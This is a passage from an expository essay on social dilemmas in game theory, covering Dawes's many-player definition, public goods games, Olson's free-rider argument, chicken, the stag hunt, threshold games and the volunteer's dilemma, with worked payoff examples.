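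This bears on whether a player should always choose a dominant strategy, though it doesn't refute the premise that neither choice affects the other. Everyone agrees that dominance is a bad guide when the choice influences the outcome. A student might prefer not to study whether she is going to pass or fail, but she should still study, because studying raises her chance of passing. Causal theorists think influence is the only exception to the dominance rule, while evidential theorists also make an exception for correlation.

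### Promises and dispositions

A contract enforced by a court would remove the dilemma by penalizing any player who broke it, but a promise alone does not change the payoffs. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that two prisoners who want only the shortest sentence would each do better to break an agreement to stay silent, so making one is pointless.

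People may still behave as though someone would enforce the agreement. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore 2006) reports that somewhat more than half of players cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in an experiment. Binmore thinks the game reminds them of everyday dealings in which people meet again and punish cheats, and that they follow the habit that works there until experience teaches them otherwise. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a voluntary contribution game to her research assistants among the Orma, an East African people, they at once called it the "harambee" game, after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. The villagers contributed generously, though the game, unlike the custom, had no penalty for giving nothing. On this account, players cooperate because they do not treat the game as a single meeting, rather than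 because they prefer joint cooperation.

The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known attempt to show that cooperation can be rational even in a single game. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contrasts a *straightforward maximiser*, who always makes the choice with the highest payoff, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers who meet get R each, while a straightforward maximiser who meets one gets P, because both defect. The constrained disposition therefore yields a higher payoff. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, and so it is rational to cooperate.

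Gauthier did not need people to be fully transparent. He thought they were at least translucent, so that others could often tell what they were like. Suppose a share *c* of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability *p* and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser deceives and exploits a constrained one with probability *e*. The constrained disposition then has the higher average payoff if

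*p*/*e* > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × (P − S)/(R − P).

With the standard payoffs and equal numbers of each kind, constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than two and a half times as often as they are deceived. If they are a tenth of the population, they must recognise each other more than six and a half times as often as they are deceived.

Binmore doubts that people can read each other so well, and calls the assumption the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He notes that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. This is a serious objection to applying the theory, but Gauthier's conclusion would face a problem even if everyone were transparent. Macintosh sets out the problem by imagining that the players reveal their dispositions and then choose in turn. Being a constrained maximiser is useful because it induces the other player to cooperate. Once the other player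 has chosen, it brings no further benefit, and the best disposition to have is a defector's. By Gauthier's own standard, a rational player should now switch and defect. The other player can foresee this and will not cooperate. A disposition that nobody could give up would avoid the problem, but then the player would cooperate because they were forced to, not because cooperating was rational at that moment.

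The objection is much weaker if the question is what kind of player to build. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied computer programs that could read one another before choosing, and a program cannot abandon its own instructions after its opponent has moved. Two programs that each wait to see what the other does can run for ever without choosing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson built an approximation of constrained maximisation that cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defect. He also built a program that did equally well in those matches and exploited programs that always cooperate. Gauthier was therefore right that it can be advantageous to be a conditional cooperator, but it is disputed whether this makes each cooperative act rational when the time comes to perform it.

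Gauthier later attacked the rule about dominant strategies directly. He thought it absurd for a theory of rationality to recommend choices that leave everybody worse off, and proposed that rational players who expect cooperation should aim for a Pareto optimal outcome. Orthodox theorists reply that neither player chooses for both, and each would still gain by defecting.

Van Basshuysen finds another fault by applying the new theory to two drivers heading straight at each other, each of whom wants the other to swerve. Gauthier's rule is to pick a Pareto optimal equilibrium wherever one exists. This game has two, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. They are mirror images, so the drivers have no rational basis for choosing between them. The rule also excludes the obvious compromise, in which both swerve, because that is not an equilibrium. This damages a theory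 meant to justify mutually beneficial compromise, although it leaves open whether some other theory could do better.

Macintosh proposes that players should change what they want. The economist Amartya Sen had observed that two people who acted as if they most wanted joint cooperation would do better, even by their original selfish preferences, than two who acted on those preferences. But a player who becomes unselfish invites exploitation, and a player who wants to cooperate only if the other does may still not know what the other will do. Macintosh therefore describes a set of preferences that favours cooperating only with people who have adopted the same set, and defecting against everyone else. A prisoner who could acquire these preferences, and show that they were genuine, would have a selfish reason to do so before the game began. If both players did this, they would no longer rank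 the outcomes T > R > P > S when they came to choose, and cooperating would best satisfy their new preferences.

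## From two players to many: Dawes's definition of a social dilemma

Gauthier's and Macintosh's solutions both require each player to recognise what kind of person the other is. That is hard with a single partner and impossible for someone in a city of strangers deciding whether to drive to work. Dawes gives the example of Eugene, Oregon, which asked its residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the pollution, so each resident is better off driving, and anyone who cycles still breathes the drivers' exhaust. Yet they would all be better off if everybody cycled than if everybody drove.

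Four payoffs are not enough to describe this situation, because a resident's payoff depends on how many of the others drive. One could keep the four payoffs by giving every cooperator S whenever anyone defects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether many real situations work this way. In this case, a single driver does not spoil the air for everyone who cycles.

### Dawes's two conditions

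Dawes considers N players who each either cooperate or defect. He writes C(m) for the payoff to a cooperator, and D(m) for the payoff to a defector, when m players in all cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if it meets two conditions:

1. D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1.
2. C(N) > D(0).

In the first condition, m is the number of *other* players who cooperate. A player who joins them brings the number of cooperators to m + 1 and gets C(m + 1), while a player who defects gets D(m). The first condition therefore means that defecting is dominant. The second means that everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Universal defection is then a *deficient equilibrium*, one that every player likes less than some other possible outcome. With two players, D(1), C(2), D(0) and C(1) are T, R, P and S, and the conditions reduce to T > R > P > S.

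The "+ 1" is needed to compare two choices open to one person. Comparing D(m) with C(m), an easy mistake, compares two people in the same outcome. Suppose that three people can each pay 10 to give all three of them 12 each. Those who don't pay always end up 10 ahead of those who do, yet everyone should pay, because each payment brings the payer a profit of 2.

Dawes's definition of a social dilemma avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Defining a dilemma as a case in which people harm others more than they benefit themselves would require such comparisons, for example between a driver's convenience and the damage to a cyclist's lungs.

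His two conditions avoid such comparisons, but they assume that everyone faces the same payoffs. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, discusses industries that share the dirty air with everybody else but profit far more from polluting. Such a firm may prefer universal pollution to universal restraint, and would then lose from an agreement that everyone should stop. Its neighbours still suffer, but this is not a social dilemma in the strict sense because the second condition fails for the firm.

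### A ten-player example and Schelling's two lines

Suppose that each of ten neighbours can contribute 10 to a shared project, and that each contribution is worth 3 to every one of the ten, including the contributor. If m of them contribute, the payoffs are

C(m) = 3m − 10 and D(m) = 3m.

Someone who contributes when m others do gets 3(m + 1) − 10, or 3m − 7, instead of 3m. The first condition holds because contributing lowers a player's payoff by 7 whatever the others do. The second holds because each player gets C(10) = 20 if all contribute, but D(0) = 0 if each does what is individually best and contributes nothing.

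The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a paper from 1973, studied choices between two options that affect other people, and he drew them as a pair of lines on a graph. The horizontal axis can show how many others contribute, from none to nine, and the vertical axis the player's own payoff. In the ten-player example, the line for contributing rises from −7 to 20. The line for not contributing runs parallel to it, 7 units higher, from 0 to 27. The first condition means that the defectors' line is higher all the way along. The second means that the right-hand end of the cooperators' line, at 20, is higher than the left-hand end of the defectors' line, at 0. (If the axis counts all the cooperators, as in Dawes's own graphs, one has to compare each point on the defectors' line with the point one step to the right on the cooperators' line.)

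The graph also shows how many people must cooperate for the cooperators to benefit. Three contributors lose 1 each, but four gain 2 each, so any four neighbours could do better than under universal defection even if the other six contributed nothing. Each of the four would still gain 7 by dropping out.

Schelling's paper opens with a *Newsweek* report from 1969, published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and according to the magazine, only fear or a rule making helmets compulsory would lead more players to wear them. If the disadvantage exists only against opponents without helmets, it disappears when everybody wears one. In that case, a player could sensibly refuse to wear a helmet and still vote for the rule.

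Schelling's lines can also bend or cross. Crossing lines describe other games, including some in which a group needs a minimum number of contributors. Even when the lines don't cross, Dawes's conditions do not guarantee that universal cooperation is best for the group. In a three-player game, for example, suppose each cooperator earns −1, 3 or 4 when one, two or three players cooperate, and each defector earns 0, 4 or 8 when none, one or two cooperate. Both conditions hold, but the group's total is 14 when two players cooperate and only 12 when all three do. The players would therefore earn more by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating, as in two-player games that fail Rapoport and Chammah's turn-taking condition. This can't happen when the lines are straight and parallel, because each additional cooperator then raises the group's total by C(N) − D(0), which is 20 in the ten-player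 example.

### Dawes's two games and Hamburger's equivalence

Dawes illustrates his definition with two games that experimenters had used. In the "take some" game, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip at the same moment. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3, but every player, including the holder, then pays a $1 fine. Holding up red is a simple model of polluting, since the player gains $2 after the fine and costs each of the others $1.

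In the "give some" game, each of five players can either keep $8 or have the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Giving resembles contributing to a *public good*, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. The table shows the payoffs in dollars.

| Others who cooperate | Take some: cooperate | Take some: defect | Give some: cooperate | Give some: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
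| **0** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| **3** | | | 9 | 17 |
| **4** | | | 12 | 20 |

In the first game, a player always earns $1 more by defecting, but all three players earn $1 each if they all choose blue chips and nothing if they all choose red. In the second, a player always earns $8 more by defecting, but all five earn $12 each if they all give and only $8 each if they all keep.

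Both games have parallel straight lines, and Henry Hamburger proved in 1973 that any dilemma of this kind is equivalent to a set of two-player dilemmas. Suppose that everyone plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, but has to make the same choice in all of them. When m players in all cooperate, a cooperator meets m − 1 cooperators and N − m defectors, while a defector meets m cooperators and N − m − 1 defectors. Adding up the games gives

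C(m) = (m − 1)R + (N − m)S

D(m) = mT + (N − m − 1)P.

These are straight lines with slopes R − S and T − P. They are parallel when T − R equals P − S, that is, when greed equals fear. The proof also works in reverse, since one can start from the lines and solve for the four payoffs. For example, the "give some" game is equivalent to four two-player games in which each player either keeps $2 or gives the partner $3, so T is 5, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. The ten-player example is equivalent to nine games in which a player can give up 7/9 to give the partner 3.

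Under the two formulas, the total advantage of defecting is greed multiplied by the number of others who cooperate, plus fear multiplied by the number who defect. With the standard payoffs, greed is larger than fear, so this advantage grows as more of the others cooperate.

The equivalence holds only for the payoffs. Someone playing nine separate games could cooperate with eight neighbours and defect against the ninth, but nobody can withhold clean air from just one neighbour.

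### The public goods game

Economists usually study these problems with the *public goods game*. Each of n players starts with an endowment E and contributes any part of it to a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by k and divides the result equally among all n players, whatever they gave. A player who contributes g when the contributions total G ends up with

E − g + kG/n.

A player gets back k/n for each unit they contribute, so contributing nothing is dominant when k < n. Each player ends up with kE if everybody contributes everything and with E if nobody contributes anything, so universal contribution is better for all when k > 1. The game is therefore a social dilemma when 1 < k < n, as Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) also show in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*. The ten-player example is this game with E = 10, k = 3 and n = 10, except that its payoffs leave out the 10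 each person starts with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives different limits, 2 < k < nE, which are wrong. With two players, an endowment of 10 and k = 1.5, the four payoffs are 17.5, 15, 10 and 7.5, which make a prisoner's dilemma even though k is below 2. A k of 3 is within the Encyclopedia's range, but a player who contributes 10 then gets 15 back, and so should contribute no matter what the other player does. The lower limit comes from subtracting the endowment from kE, but kE is already what each player ends up with.

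### Do larger groups do worse?

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, challenged the widespread assumption that groups pursue their common interests much as individuals pursue their own. He argued that, unless a group is small or can compel or reward its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". A *free rider*, who shares in a benefit without contributing to it, does better than those who contribute.

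Olson returned to the argument in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), with the example of farmers who would all gain from an import tariff. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and his dues are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed seldom have organisations that work mainly for them, which Olson saw as support for his theory. Large groups that do organise usually use what he called *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Many unions have made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations have collected most of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that cooperatives pay to farmers.

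These examples show that large groups find it hard to organise, but they do not show that size itself is the cause. Olson thinks it is, because a member of a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever they do for the group, while a member of a group of a million gets a millionth. The public goods game has this property if k stays the same as the group grows. With k = 3, someone who contributes 10 gets back 15 in a group of two, 3 in a group of ten and 0.03 in a group of a thousand. If everyone contributes, each person still gains 20, but someone who contributes alone makes a profit of 5 in the group of two and a loss of almost 10 in the group of a thousand. *The Commons Dilemma Game* has the same property, because each defector's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows.

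But each member's share of the benefit does not have to shrink as the group grows. One more listener does not make a radio broadcast less useful to the others. Suppose each contribution of 10 is worth 3 to every member, however many members there are. A contributor then loses 7 net in a group of ten, a hundred or a million. In a group of three, even the group as a whole loses, since it gets 9 for each 10 contributed. In a group of a hundred, universal contribution would leave each person 290 better off, and four contributors are still enough to do better than if nobody contributed. The larger group has more to gain from cooperation, and a smaller proportion of its members need to contribute for the contributors to come out ahead. Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, also think that in realistic cases the incentive to defect does not depend on the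 number of players. They think it grows with the number of cooperators, because a further contribution is worth less when the group already has plenty of the good.

Olson's tariff is a mixed case because each farmer gets the full rise in price, however many farmers there are, but the chance that one farmer's dues will make the difference may fall as the number of farmers grows. The psychologist David Messick modelled a union in which every worker receives a prize if the union succeeds, and the chance of success equals the proportion of workers who join. If the prize is worth 1,000 to each worker and dues are 50, joining is worthwhile only when there are fewer than 20 workers. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer objected that, without further assumptions about how people judge probabilities, the chance of falling exactly one contribution short need not decline as the group grows. Dawes found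 the decline plausible, since a candidate for governor is less likely to lose by three votes than a candidate for a city council. He is probably right about elections, but the answer could differ for other goods.

Even where the share does shrink, a selfish player's choice need not change. Such a player gives nothing whether the return on every 10 contributed is 3 or 0.03. So for purely selfish players, Olson's contrast between small and large groups needs further support. He relied partly on very small groups, in which one member's share may cover the cost of acting alone, and partly on bargaining. Two large firms that would both profit from a tax loophole can see what the other is doing and reach an agreement, while no two members of a huge group have any reason to bargain with each other.

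People in experiments don't follow the simple version of his prediction. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory games with groups of up to 100 people. Large groups provided a public good in the same way as small ones, even when a single contribution had almost no effect. This is evidence against a general rule that people give less as groups grow, but it is weaker evidence about trade unions or lobbies because the experimenters had already organised the groups.

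### What two-player experiments leave out

Dawes thought that by 1980 psychologists might have published more than a thousand experiments in which students played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner. He left all of them out of his review of social dilemmas because he believed two-player games differ from larger ones in three important ways.

With two players, all the harm from a defection falls on one person. In the ten-player example, a defection reduces the others' payoffs by 27 in total, but by only 3 each. Someone who would not take 27 from a friend may have few qualms about taking 3 from each of nine people.

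Larger groups also make anonymity possible. A player with one partner can work out from their own payoff what the partner did, but a contributor in the ten-player example who receives 17 knows only that one person defected, not who. Dawes saw how much anonymity can matter in an experiment he ran with McTavish and Shaklee, in which groups of eight played once for money. Universal cooperation earned each person $2.50, and defecting always earned $8 more than cooperating. In a trial run, one group's choices were public. The three defectors met such hostility that they stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone, and the researchers decided against making choices public when the stakes were high. In the main experiment, 72 per cent cooperated in groups that could talk beforehand and 31 per cent in groups that could not.

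Dawes's third objection is that, in a repeated two-player game, each player can try to steer the other by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. If this works, defecting may no longer be the better choice, and the players may not be in a dilemma. In a larger group, nobody can aim a defection at one person. A neighbour who stops contributing to punish a free rider takes 3 from each of the other nine, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The neighbour also saves 7, so the others can't easily tell the punishment from free riding.

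### Free riding and foul dealing

Defectors also differ in how badly off they leave cooperators. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes free riding from *foul dealing* in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* and *Free Riding and Foul Dealing* (Pettit, 1986). A lone free rider leaves the cooperators worse off than if everybody had cooperated, but still better off than if nobody had. A lone foul dealer leaves them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. When all players have the same payoffs, we can tell the two apart by comparing C(N − 1) with D(0). In the ten-player example these are 17 and 0, so a lone defector is a free rider. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector is always a foul dealer, because the cooperator gets S, which is less than the P they would have got if both had defected.

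Pettit's example of foul dealing with many players is a violent community whose members agree to destroy their weapons on the same day. They would all be safer if everyone did so. But someone who secretly keeps a gun can dominate the rest, who would have been safer if everyone had stayed armed.

The difference affects whether the cooperators can credibly threaten to retaliate. Victims of a foul dealer do better if they all stop cooperating, so a potential foul dealer has reason to believe their threat to stop. If the nine contributors in the ten-player example all stopped because of one free rider, each contributor's payoff would fall from 17 to 0. Pettit therefore expects free riding to persist in many repeated situations where the fear of retaliation would deter foul dealing, although a free rider does less harm than a foul dealer.

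The "give some" game is close to the boundary between free riding and foul dealing. One defector leaves the other four players with $9 each, slightly more than the $8 they would get if everybody kept the money. If a second player defects, the two defectors get $17 each and the three remaining givers get $6. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a broader definition, under which a game allows foul dealing if a player can do better than under universal cooperation while pushing someone else below what they would get under universal defection. By that definition the second defector is a foul dealer, although the first was only a free rider. The ten-player example does not allow foul dealing even under this definition, because contributors do not fall below zero until seven people have defected, and by then each defector gets only 9, less than the 20 each would get if all ten contributed.

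## Chicken, assurance and threshold games

Defecting is dominant in every game that meets Dawes's two conditions, but people can also fail to cooperate when neither choice is dominant. A prisoner's dilemma combines greed (T > R) with fear (P > S), while other games have only one. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states that these terms refer to differences between payoffs, not to emotions.

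Swapping payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma produces the other games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses one with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Swapping P and S removes fear and gives chicken. Swapping T and R removes greed and gives an assurance game. Swapping both pairs removes both motives and makes cooperation dominant.

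### Chicken

In Chicken, the game to which van Basshuysen applied Gauthier's rule, two drivers head straight at each other. Biologists often call it the *snowdrift game*, after a situation in which snow blocks a road and traps two drivers. Suppose getting home is worth 4 to each driver. Clearing the road subtracts 3 from the payoff of a driver who shovels alone, but only 1 from each driver's payoff if they share the work.

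| | Second driver shovels | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver shovels** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First driver waits** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better to wait if they expect the other to shovel, and to shovel if they expect the other to wait. The game has two equilibria in which one driver does all the work. Neither is deficient, because sharing the work would lower the idle driver's payoff by 1. But the drivers want different equilibria, and each gains by convincing the other that they themselves will never shovel. If neither shovels, both get the worst outcome.

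In another equilibrium, each driver shovels with probability one-half. Shovelling and waiting then both give an average payoff of 2, so neither driver can gain by changing the odds. This equilibrium is deficient, since both would get 3 by sharing the work, and a quarter of the time nobody clears the road. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, note that a mixture of this kind is the only stable state when members of a large population play chicken in random pairs. In that state, some members cooperate, but fewer than would be best for the population.

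### The assurance game

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) values a share of the deer at 4 and a hare at 3, and assumes that a hare hunter succeeds whatever the other hunter does.

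| | Second hunter hunts stag | Second hunter hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag alone gets nothing instead of 3. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but both hunters are worse off when they hunt hare. They end up there because they doubt that the other will stay with the stag hunt, not because they want to exploit each other. Skyrms finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

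A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and 3 from a hare, and so should hunt stag only if *p* is above three-quarters. A hunter with no idea what the other will do might treat the two choices as equally likely, and would then expect 2 from the stag and 3 from a hare. Game theorists therefore call hunting hare the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In general, defecting is risk-dominant in an assurance game when T + P > R + S, and in the stag hunt these sums are 6 and 4. Not all assurance games are this risky. With T and R swapped in Leibo and colleagues' payoffs, both sums are 4, so cooperating is better whenever the other player is more likely than not to cooperate.

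Larger groups need more trust. Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they shared, but a thousand people never could. Suppose the stag hunt needs ten hunters, with the same payoffs as before, and each of the other nine is independently 90 per cent likely to stay. The chance that all nine stay is only 39 per cent, so a sensible hunter goes after the hare. Each of the nine would have to be about 97 per cent likely to stay to make hunting the stag worthwhile.

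In experiments that Skyrms reviews, hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round, even when hunting hare was risk-dominant. When players kept changing partners within a group, some groups ended up all hunting stag and others all hunting hare, depending mainly on how many members had hunted stag at the start.

### When interests do not conflict

Swapping both pairs of payoffs gives R = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Two neighbouring shopkeepers deciding whether to light their windows at night might face these payoffs. A lit window brings its owner extra custom worth 1 after the electricity bill and makes the street more pleasant, which is worth 3 to the shop next door.

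| | Second shopkeeper lights up | Second shopkeeper stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| **First shopkeeper lights up** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **First shopkeeper stays dark** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each shopkeeper gains 1 by lighting up, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the outcome both like best. Neither greed nor fear gives them a reason not to light up, although each still benefits when the other lights up.

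### Which games count as social dilemmas

In Dawes's strict sense, only the prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, because defecting is dominant only in that game. In 1998 the sociologist Peter Kollock proposed a weaker test, that a game should have at least one deficient equilibrium. The assurance game passes. Chicken passes only if the test also counts the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize between swerving and going straight, because the two equilibria in which only one driver swerves are not deficient.

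In *The psychology of social dilemmas*, Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) define a social dilemma as any situation in which each person is at times tempted not to cooperate, and everyone is worse off if all give in than if all cooperate. They chose this definition to include both chicken and the assurance game, and to cover delayed consequences, which Dawes's definition leaves out. For example, a fishing crew gets its extra catch today, but the stock may take years to collapse.

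The word "tempting" is the weak point of their definition. One reason they give for defecting in an assurance game is that a player may care more about beating the other than about doing well. But such a player prefers defecting alone to joint cooperation, so if the payoffs include everything the players care about, the game is not an assurance game. Their other reason, the belief that the other player will defect, is enough to show that defecting can be tempting in an assurance game.

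The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache gave a more exact version of the wider idea in 2002. A two-player game is a social dilemma on their account if

1. R > P,
2. R > S,
3. 2R > T + S, and
4. T > R or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition makes the list wider than Dawes's definition, and the third, Rapoport and Chammah's turn-taking condition, makes it narrower. The game with T raised to 8 is a dilemma under Dawes's definition but not under Macy and Flache's. All four definitions include a prisoner's dilemma that meets the turn-taking condition and exclude the shopkeepers' game, but they differ on the other cases.

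| Definition | Chicken | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma in which taking turns pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dawes** | No | No | Yes |
| **Kollock** | Only if players can leave their choice to chance | Yes | Yes |
| **Van Lange and colleagues** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Macy and Flache** | Only if 2R > T + S | Yes | No |

Leibo and colleagues adopted this list for learning agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends it to players with different payoffs by requiring that both have greed or both have fear. This excludes a pair in which one player has only greed and the other only fear. Such a pair has no equilibrium unless the players randomize, because the player with fear wants to match the other's choice while the player with greed wants to differ.

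Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways, and Peña and Nöldeke count how many of these rankings different definitions of a social dilemma accept. The biologist Martin Nowak's definition accepts eight, while Peña and Nöldeke's accepts three: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the assurance game in which T > P. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) gets the same three games by adding T > P to Macy and Flache's list of conditions, so that defectors as well as cooperators always prefer a partner who cooperates. Taken strictly, the added condition excludes Skyrms's stag hunt, where T equals P because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

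### Ten neighbours and a threshold

Many shared projects are worth little until enough people contribute. A bridge that reaches halfway across a river is useless, and some accounts of dangerous climate change assume a similar threshold. Suppose each of the ten neighbours can again pay 10, but now all ten receive 30 each if at least six pay, and nothing otherwise. Nobody gets a refund if the project fails.

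| Others who pay | Payoff for paying | Payoff for not paying |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 4** | −10 | 0 |
| **Exactly 5** | 20 | 0 |
| **6 to 9** | 20 | 30 |

Not paying is better in every row but one, and because of that exception it is not a dominant strategy. It is an equilibrium for nobody to pay, because anyone who paid alone would lose 10. It is also an equilibrium for exactly six to pay, because a payer who dropped out would fall from 20 to 0, and a non-payer who joined in would fall from 30 to 20. No other number of payers is an equilibrium, because with one to five, each payer is wasting 10, and with seven or more, any one of them could stop without losing the benefit.

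There are 210 ways to choose six payers from the ten neighbours, and everyone would rather have any of these groups pay than have no project. But each neighbour would most like to be among the four who don't pay. The problem is therefore who will bear the cost, as well as whether the group will cooperate. The neighbours gain 240 in total when six pay and only 200 when all ten do, so universal cooperation isn't the best outcome.

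Moving the threshold changes the type of game. If the project needs all ten neighbours to pay, the game is a many-player assurance game. If it needs only one, the game resembles chicken, because each neighbour should pay only if nobody else will. Peña and Nöldeke call games with thresholds in between "teamwork dilemmas".

All this assumes that the neighbours can predict one another. For a neighbour who can't, paying the cost of 10 is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly five others will pay is above a third. If the other nine each pay independently with the same probability, that chance is never more than 26 per cent. A selfish neighbour with no better information should therefore never pay, just as in the original game. If the project were worth 50 to each person, the required chance would fall to 20 per cent, and paying would make sense for someone who expected about five of the others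 to pay.

Elections have the same structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 25 supporters of a proposal need 13 votes, and each would rather stay at home if the proposal will pass anyway. A supporter's vote changes the result only if exactly 12 of the others vote. Members of a small committee may know when their vote will be decisive, but a single vote almost never decides a national election, so people who vote in one probably have other reasons.

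### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the case with a threshold of one and called it the *volunteer's dilemma*. *Let George Do It* gives the example of a hazard that goes unreported because everybody believes someone else will call. One call is enough for a group of any size, so adding members should make the problem easier, but it also gives each member more people to leave it to.

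Suppose that volunteering costs *c*, that one volunteer brings every member a benefit *b*, and that all *N* members volunteer with the same probability. In equilibrium, volunteering and waiting have the same expected payoff, so the chance that none of the others volunteers equals *c*/*b*. Each person therefore volunteers with probability 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), and the chance that nobody does is (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). With a benefit of 30 and a cost of 10, each of two neighbours volunteers two-thirds of the time, and nobody does 11 per cent of the time. With ten neighbours, each volunteers less than 12 per cent of the time, and nobody does 30 per cent of the time. As the group grows further, the chance that nobody volunteers rises towards a third.

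The evidence supports only part of this. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often. *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), an experiment in which people played once in groups of 3 to about 100, found that volunteering neither rose nor fell steadily as groups grew.

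Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, tested the theory on more than 2,000 online workers who did not know they were in an experiment. After a paid job rating comments for hate speech, the workers could volunteer to rate 30 more. Everyone in a team got a 90-cent bonus if at least one member volunteered. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, so the largest teams had about 150 volunteers each when one was enough. Team size made little difference even though 93 per cent of the workers could recall it.

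Workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were more willing to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of what a selfish player should do in chicken. The researchers suggest that these workers did not want to look selfish. They may also have cared about the work, because team size did make a difference in a further experiment where workers were told their extra ratings would serve no purpose beyond the bonus. So a game can have the monetary payoffs of chicken but be closer to an assurance game once the players' own preferences are taken into account.

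### Is the prisoner's dilemma the wrong model?

Skyrms thinks theories of the social contract should centre on the stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma. Life under the contract has to be an equilibrium, or people would abandon it. Life without it has to be one too, or people would easily adopt the contract. The stag hunt has both equilibria, while the prisoner's dilemma has only the second. Binmore and the economist Robert Sugden make a related complaint, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if cooperation is not an equilibrium, the "problem" of how rational players can achieve it has no solution.

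One reply is that people often have to create the good equilibrium first. Skyrms himself shows that a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if the players expect to meet again and refuse to cooperate with anyone who has defected. Without those future meetings, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so that remains the right model for people who have no such arrangement, and it explains why they need one. Thresholds don't always support the critics' case either, since the ten neighbours had no reason to pay once they couldn't predict what the others would do.

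Skyrms accepts that repeating the game only replaces one problem with another, because constant defection is still an equilibrium. The online essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* adds that repeated games usually have many good equilibria, which favour different players. People who trust each other may still fail to cooperate because they can't agree on terms.

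The critics are right about any case in which people would cooperate if they were sure that others would. How common such cases are is a factual question. Binmore's two questions about Adam show which game is being played, because the first tests for greed and the second for fear.

The answers matter because each game needs a different remedy. In *From Tragedy to Win-win*, Bruns (2018) describes how changes in the ranking of outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then into a game in which interests fully agree. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation dominant. Without the fine, telling players that others will cooperate doesn't help, because they would defect anyway. In an assurance game, that information may be all they need, and a fine is useful mainly because it gives them a reason to trust the others.

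In chicken, reassurance can backfire, because a driver who is certain that the other will shovel does better by waiting. The players need a way to share the burden or take turns. The ten neighbours face the problems of both chicken and assurance. Refunding the payers if the project fails would remove the fear of wasting 10, but each neighbour would still hope that six others would pay. They could draw lots to choose the six payers, which would give everyone an expected payoff of 24, compared with 20 if all ten paid. The six chosen would then be in an assurance game, because each should pay only if the other five will.

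## Repeated play between two players

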